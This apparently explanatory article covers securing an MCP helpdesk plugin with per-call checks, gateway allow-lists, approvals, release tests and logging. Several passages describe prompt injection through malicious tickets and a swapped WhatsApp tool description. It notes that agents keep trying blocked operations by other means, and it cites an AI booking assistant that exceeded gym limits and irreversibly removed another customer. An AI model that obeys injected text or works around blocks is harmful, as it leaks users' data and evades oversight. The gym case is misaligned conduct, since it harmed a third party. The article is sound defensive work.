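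A scope also can't distinguish between records. `tickets:read` covers both ticket 4812 and ticket 977. The company can't create a scope for every ticket, since new tickets arrive all day and the authorization server issues the token before anyone knows which ticket the employee will ask about.

Scopes also can't restrict a call based on earlier calls. If a malicious ticket makes the plugin read a customer's profile and then post it in a comment, the plugin's scopes permit each call.

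The Model Context Protocol's security guide lists relying on a token's scopes without further server checks as a common mistake. There is little dispute that scopes alone are not enough. They limit the damage from a stolen token or a flaw in the plugin, but the server still has to decide whether a particular request is acceptable.

### Checking the record and the call

The simplest fix for the ticket 977 problem is for the backend to check whether the employee may see the ticket, which it can do if the plugin sends a token that identifies the employee. The same check then covers the plugin, the company's own website and any script that calls the backend, and it doesn't depend on the plugin's developer remembering to add it.

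If the backend accepts only a shared credential, the plugin server has to make the check itself. It should take the employee's identity from the verified token, not from the model's arguments. The security guide recommends storing each identifier that the server issues, such as one for a shopping basket, under the ID of the user it belongs to, so that someone who guesses another person's identifier can't use it.

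NHI Mgmt Group recommends going beyond fixed permissions and deciding each call when it arrives, using the user's current role, the tool's arguments and the record involved. A small version for the helpdesk's ticket tools could look like this:

```python
def decide(caller, tool, arguments):
    employee = directory.lookup(caller.user_id)       # current role and departments
    ticket = tickets.lookup(arguments["ticket_id"])

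    if ticket.department not in employee.departments:
        return "deny"
    if tool == "set_ticket_status" and ticket.owner != employee.id:
        return "ask"
    return "allow"
```

An employee in sales is refused ticket 977. If an employee changes departments at noon, the change takes effect on the next call, because the function looks up the employee's departments each time. An employee has to confirm before changing the status of a colleague's ticket.

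The function above works because it compares the employee with the ticket. A rule based only on roles would have been too crude, because two people with the same job may be responsible for different customers. NHI Mgmt Group does treat role-based access control, in which permissions depend on a person's job, as a better tool than scopes for deciding individual calls.

This approach requires two lookups for each call, and someone has to write and maintain the rules. If the staff directory is down, the plugin has to refuse requests, or an attacker could get past the rules by overloading the directory. The function also doesn't work for a search, which has no ticket number and may return a hundred tickets from several departments. The server has to filter those results by what the employee may read, and a backend that receives the employee's identity can do this more reliably than a plugin that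 removes tickets afterward.

The function also can't catch a leak through two permitted calls, because the server would need a record of what a user's earlier calls returned. MCP no longer has sessions that could help, so the plugin's developer would have to store a note such as "this conversation has read text from a customer" and refuse public comments after that. The server may be unable to detect where one conversation ends and the next begins, so a cautious rule would sometimes block an employee who only wants to reply to a customer. The helpdesk's internal-note tool prevents the same leak without any record-keeping.

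## Enforcing and testing the limits on the server

Even with a token limited to two scopes, the helpdesk plugin can reach 26 operations that it doesn't show, including ticket deletion. The company can block this extra access on its own servers, where neither the model nor the chat user can change the rules. It should start with the controls that remove operations altogether, because those keep working when a later control fails.

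### Taking debug, administrative and internal routes out of reach

The helpdesk's eight debug operations have no place in production, so the company should leave their code out of the production build. If the build process can't do that, the program can add the routes only when a setting names the development environment:

```python
if settings.environment == "development":
    app.include_router(debug_routes)
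```

A missing or misspelled setting then leaves the routes out. The more obvious condition, `!= "production"`, would add them whenever someone mistyped "production". Engineers who need to inspect the live service can log in to the server with their own accounts and run a command there, which doesn't open a route.

The company can run the 12 administrative and 8 internal operations at a separate address that accepts connections only from the management console, the billing system and the search indexer. Allowing connections from the whole company network would be too loose, because that network includes the plugin server and the laptops on which engineers run coding agents. The company must also remove these routes from the program at the ordinary address, because running the same program at both addresses would leave them available there.

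The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a fictional organization much like the helpdesk company. Its agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component and can then call account-management functions, because the agent relies on stored permission decisions instead of checking each request. The agent is poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them. Putting billing on a separate network would have contained the break-in.

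### A gateway with a list of routes

A gateway between the plugin server and the API can compare each request's method and path with a list. In simplified form, the helpdesk's list would look like this:

```yaml
caller: helpdesk-plugin
default: refuse
allow:
  - GET   /tickets
  - GET   /tickets/{number}
  - GET   /tickets/{number}/comments
  - GET   /customers/{number}
  - GET   /articles
  - GET   /articles/{number}
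  - POST  /tickets/{number}/comments
  - PATCH /tickets/{number}
```

The gateway answers any other request with a 403 error and doesn't pass it on. Because this is an allow-list, it also blocks operations that developers add later.

The list of allowed routes applies only to the plugin because the company's website uses the same API and needs most of the other routes. The gateway can identify the plugin by the client name in its token. The API must also accept connections only from the gateway. Otherwise, anyone on the company network who has the token can bypass the gateway.

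`{number}` should match only digits. A wildcard such as `/tickets/*` would match a future `GET /tickets/export`. It might also match a path containing `../`, which the backend would resolve to a different route. The gateway should refuse such paths instead of cleaning them up.

A route list doesn't restrict the request body. The plugin's tool uses `PATCH /tickets/{number}` only to change a ticket's status, but someone who stole the plugin's token could use the same route to change the ticket's owner. The API must therefore reject every field except the status in requests made with that token.

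#### Gateways that read MCP messages

Other gateways sit in front of the plugin server and filter tools. Tyk and MuleSoft both sell gateways that, according to their documentation, reject calls to a blocked tool and remove it from the list that clients receive. A company can use this to restrict a plugin it didn't write.

MCP's July 2026 revision makes it easier for gateways to filter tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to reject a request if the tool name in its `Mcp-Name` header differs from the one in its body. Without that rule, a gateway could approve a harmless name in the header while the server ran a different tool named in the body. A server can also label a parameter so that clients copy its value into a header. GitHub uses one tool for both creating and deleting pull-request reviews. If it labeled that tool's `method` parameter, a gateway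 could let the model create reviews but not delete them.

A gateway that relies on these headers needs some care:

- Older clients don't send `Mcp-Name`, so the gateway has to read the body of their requests or refuse them.
- The protocol lets clients encode a tool name in Base64, a way of writing any text in plain characters. A deny-list that compares names without decoding them could miss a blocked tool, whereas an allow-list would refuse the unfamiliar text.
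- According to Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, refusing a call because of its header is always safe, but the gateway should read the body before allowing a sensitive one.

An MCP gateway can inspect the tool's name but not the request that the plugin server sends to the API. If the helpdesk plugin had FastMCP's path flaw, a call to `get_ticket` would pass the MCP gateway and could then read the debug configuration. An API gateway would detect the altered path and refuse the request. It also needs no special software, so a company that owns its API should build the API gateway first. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency warns that MCP-aware security proxies are still immature and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

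### Role and record checks in the API

The plugin's route list doesn't restrict an employee who calls the API with their own login, or a coding agent that uses an engineer's login. For these callers, the API itself has to check their role and their access to the record.

For roles, the safest rule is that every route must declare who may use it, and the program won't start if any route doesn't. A forgotten declaration then causes a failed release, which developers notice at once, instead of an open route, which they may never notice.

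For records, the company can put the check into the database query:

```python
def load_ticket(employee, number):
    return db.fetch_one(
        "SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = %s AND department = ANY(%s)",
        (number, employee.departments))
```

Every operation on a single ticket uses this function. When someone in sales asks for ticket 977, the personnel complaint, the query finds nothing and the API returns 404, which doesn't reveal whether the ticket exists. The search operation needs the same condition in its own query.

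### Restricting the plugin server's outgoing connections

The helpdesk's plugin server needs to contact only the gateway, the authorization server and the company's logging service. A firewall can block everything else, including the cloud provider's metadata address that Krut reached through ChatGPT. It would also have stopped the Kubernetes flaw from sending an operator's token to an attacker's server, unless that server was a permitted destination.

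A developer whose plugin calls another company's API can't put a gateway in front of that API, but can send the plugin's requests through their own proxy. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only particular URLs and methods. On an encrypted connection, an ordinary proxy sees the destination's name but not the path, so the plugin server must send its requests to the proxy itself, which checks them, adds the vendor's key and forwards them. The key then never has to be on the plugin server.

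Data can still leak through a permitted destination. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email service, that secretly sent attackers a copy of every email. Those copies presumably went out through Postmark itself, which the server needed to reach.

### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

Of the helpdesk plugin's eight operations, only adding a public comment is irreversible, because the customer may read it before anyone can delete it. The narrower tool that adds internal notes avoids this problem. If the company later lets the assistant reply to customers, a person should approve each reply before it is sent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Its examples of such actions are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records.

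MCP lets a plugin server ask for confirmation in the middle of a call. Since the July 2026 revision, the server no longer has to keep a connection open while it waits for the answer. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a client calls a tool that deletes files:

1. The server replies with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a block of text that records where the task stands.
2. The client shows the question to the user.
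3. The client repeats the original call with the user's answer and the same block of text.

The block in the example is ordinary Base64 that decodes to a list of the three files. Anyone could change that list before sending it back, and a server that trusted it might delete files the user had never agreed to, so the server should sign the text or keep its own copy. Even with a signature, a script that calls the plugin server directly can answer yes, because the question goes to the client.

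Putting the approval in the ticket system is safer. The assistant saves a draft, and the API sends it only when an employee who has signed in to the website presses a button. The plugin's token doesn't permit sending, so neither a script with that token nor an assistant misled by a malicious ticket can send the draft, though an agent that controls the employee's browser still could.

When people get too many approval requests, they stop reading them, which makes each approval a weaker safeguard. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this "consent fatigue" among 38 threats to MCP systems. Making an action reversible often works better than asking for approval. Railway, for example, now allows 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume.

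### Which control affects which route

The table below assumes the company has applied each control correctly and the API accepts connections only from the gateway, which requires a login. "Stops" means nobody can reach a hidden operation this way, and "limits" means the control reduces the number of operations or the possible harm.

| Route | Remove debug routes | Separate host | Gateway list | Role and record checks | Outgoing limits | Approval in the ticket system |
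|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an operation that checks no login | Limits | Limits | Stops | Stops | No effect | Limits |
| Using an employee's own login where the role check is missing | Limits | Limits | No effect | Stops | No effect | Limits |
| Using the plugin's leaked token | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits | No effect | Limits |
| Making the plugin server request the wrong operation, through a changed path, a hidden tool or a free choice of operation | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits | No effect | Limits |
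| Making the plugin server contact another host | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect |
| Sending a free-form query to the database | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| *Misusing a permitted operation (no hidden endpoint involved)* | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | Limits |

The gateway list stops three of the six routes to hidden endpoints but must be used with the role checks and the outgoing limits. None of the six controls affects a tool that sends free-form queries straight to a database, because those queries never pass through the API. What such a tool can do depends on the permissions of its database login.

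### The helpdesk plugin with no excess

If the helpdesk company applies the first three controls, its excess falls like this:

| After this step | Excess with the old account key | Excess with the two-scope token |
|---|---|---|
| No server controls yet | 112 | 26 |
| Remove the 8 debug operations | 104 | 26 |
| Move the 12 administrative and 8 internal operations | 84 | 26 |
| Turn on the gateway list | 0 | 0 |

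If the internal operations accept requests without a credential, the last column starts at 34 and falls to 26 when the company moves them.

The list brings the excess to zero even with the old account key, but the company still needs the narrower token. If an administrator turned the gateway off to fix a fault, or an attacker found a way around it, the old key would again reach 84 excess operations, while the token would reach only 26. The token also carries the employee's identity, which the record checks require.

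Even with an excess of zero, when the plugin can reach only its eight permitted operations, those operations can still be used on the wrong records. The model might misread a number and mark the wrong ticket as solved. A malicious ticket might contain an instruction to close a competitor's complaint, and the employee whose token the plugin uses may well have the right to close it.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case of this kind that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant booking gym classes for a user reserved them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The agency doesn't explain how the system was built, but checking that the waiting-list place belonged to the user would probably have prevented the removal.

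The company can reduce such errors further by making `set_ticket_status` require the time of the ticket's last change, which the model can get only by reading the ticket. If the model then mistypes a ticket number, the call usually fails. This doesn't stop a malicious ticket, which can instruct the model to read the target ticket first. Limiting how many tickets one employee's token can change per hour caps the damage, and recording the old values lets the company undo the changes.

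### Testing that the server refuses

The audit's earlier test of every operation showed what the credential permitted. Now the company runs the same requests again and expects most of them to fail:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send the 8 permitted operations with the plugin's token | All succeed |
| Send the other 112 with the plugin's token | The gateway refuses all of them |
| Send all 120 without a credential | The server refuses all of them |
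| Connect from the plugin server directly to the API and to the administrative host | Neither accepts the connection |
| Turn a tool off, then call it by name | The plugin server returns an error and the API receives no request |
| Request ticket 977 as a salesperson, through each tool that handles tickets | No tool returns or changes it |

The first test matters because a server that is down also refuses every request. The 112 refused operations include the 8 debug operations the company removed and the 20 it moved, since a later release might bring them back.

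A script can take the list of operations from each release, so that new ones enter the test automatically:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", routes_in_this_release() + removed_routes())
def test_plugin_route(route):
    reply = send(route, token=PLUGIN_TOKEN)
    if route in PLUGIN_LIST:
        assert reply.status < 300
    else:
        assert reply.headers.get("X-Refused-By") == "gateway"
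```

The script looks for a label that the gateway adds to its refusals, because a check for just an error code would also pass on a 400 or a 404 caused by bad test data. The script can't detect a route that someone has wrongly added to `PLUGIN_LIST`, so a second person should review every change to that file.

A working gateway can hide flaws in the API behind it. The company should therefore turn off the gateway in the test copy and resend the administrative operations with an ordinary employee's login. If any succeeds, the API is missing a role check, and an employee could exploit that without using the plugin.

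For operations that change data, the script should also check the data afterward. In the LangGraph experiment, the model wrote its refusal after the tool had run, and a server can likewise return an error after it has changed the data.

The company can run these tests on its test copy before each new release of the API, the plugin or the gateway's settings, and block the release if any test fails.

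### What to log and which refusals to investigate

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that can be used later to check whether a given text is the one the model received. For the helpdesk, the exact parameters would include the full text of every note, so the log would contain sensitive material. The company could restrict who reads the log, or record the ticket number in full and only a hash of the text. Either way, agents should not be able to write to the log or delete from it, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises.

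The plugin server's log contains the tool's name, and the gateway's log contains the resulting request. The July revision of MCP standardizes where a request carries a trace identifier, a code that each program along the way can record. With it, the company can match the two logs:

```text
plugin server   trace 7c1e   employee 318   get_ticket
gateway         trace 7c1e   employee 318   GET /debug/config   refused
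```

No ordinary use of the plugin could produce this pair, because `get_ticket` should only request a ticket. Either the server's code has a path flaw or someone has altered it. One such entry justifies taking the plugin offline even though the gateway blocked the request, because an attacker who has found the flaw may also be looking for a way around the gateway.

Other refusals are less clear:

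| Refusal | Innocent explanation | What makes it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| A call to a tool that the company has turned off | The chat application still has the old tool list | It continues after the list should have expired |
| A ticket outside the employee's departments | A mistyped number | Many numbers in sequence |
| The plugin's token from an unknown network address | The company moved the plugin server | Any other case, since the token has probably leaked |
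| An outgoing connection to an unlisted host | A software library checking for updates | The address came from a tool's arguments |
| A missing scope | An employee's first attempt to change a ticket | Requests for scopes that no tool needs |

Investigators should also check later requests from the same employee's agent. Errico and colleagues point out that agents may keep trying to complete a blocked operation by other means, and only the later requests would show these attempts.

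Refused requests don't reveal misuse of permitted operations, because the server allows those operations. To detect such misuse, the company has to look for unusual volumes of requests, such as an employee who normally reads 30 tickets a day suddenly reading 900. A patient attacker who reads 35 a day would probably go unnoticed.

### How limits loosen over time

An allow-list blocks new operations but not changes in what the permitted operations can do. If developers add a "purge" status to the helpdesk's tickets, `PATCH /tickets/{number}` can destroy data even though the gateway's list has not changed. The release test should therefore also send values that the plugin's tools never use and check that the API rejects them.

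Old entries cause the opposite problem. When the company retires a tool but leaves its route on the allow-list, the excess rises from zero to one. Temporary exceptions also tend to stay, so each should have an expiry date that the gateway enforces. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that outdated allow-lists can give agents unintended access.

#### Tools that change after approval

A user normally approves a plugin once, when connecting it. According to the NSA, a connected server can often change what it does without a new approval, and users often don't learn of the change. The agency cites a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server ran alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation, then replaced it after the second use with one that made the client reveal the user's WhatsApp messages.

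Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a notice that the tool list has changed goes only to clients that have requested it, and each client's developers decide whether the client tells the user.

A company can have its MCP gateway store a fingerprint of each tool's definition when someone approves it, and block the tool if the fingerprint changes:

```python
current = sha256(json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True).encode()).hexdigest()
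if APPROVED.get((server, tool["name"])) != current:
    block_until_reviewed(server, tool)
```

The record includes the server's name because two servers can offer tools with the same name, and clients may confuse them.

A fingerprint of the tool definition would have caught the change in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it can't detect a change to the server's code that leaves the definition the same. If the company runs the plugin server itself, it can pin the version and review each update. If another company runs the server, the plugin's user can't control the version, and only the credential's permissions limit what the new code can do.

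Fingerprints also don't show whether a plugin deserved approval in the first place. Errico and colleagues reported in 2025 that the official MCP registry required publishers to prove they owned a code repository or domain, but didn't require a code review or malware scan.

#### Scopes and servers that nobody removes

The company can use its log to find scopes that have accumulated in employees' tokens and withdraw any that an employee hasn't needed for, say, 30 days. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends removing elevated rights as soon as a task is finished. This is stricter, but the company would have to build the procedure itself.

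Finally, employees may start plugin servers that the company doesn't know about. The NSA advises scanning the network regularly for MCP servers that require no login, and comparing each scan with the last because servers can change ports. Even weekly scans would miss the shortest-lived servers.

### What government guidance recommends

The two government documents from May 2026 go further than most vendors' advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving it broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this would rule out the helpdesk plugin as it stands, since some tickets contain personnel complaints. The company could follow the advice more closely by keeping the personnel department's tickets out of the plugin, even for employees who may read them. This would be less convenient for those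 few employees, but it would put the most sensitive records out of reach of any malicious ticket.

The NSA advises running MCP servers locally when they process private data. Running the helpdesk plugin on each employee's computer would put its token there too, where a coding agent could find it. Running the server on the company's own network seems a better reading of the advice.

The July revision removed sessions from MCP, so the NSA's warning that attackers can hijack them is out of date. Akamai agrees that the revision ends this risk, but expects new ones because each plugin's developer now has to manage the state that sessions used to hold. If a developer manages that state badly, one customer may get access to another's data. The NSA's criticism that authorization is optional still applies.

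Neither document gives figures for how much any of these controls reduces incidents. The recommendations rest on the agencies' general experience with computer security and on examples, several of them invented. The lack of figures matters little for the route list, because a company can confirm with 112 requests that its gateway refuses the requests it should. It matters more for human approval and log monitoring, whose value depends on how carefully people read the approval requests and logs.
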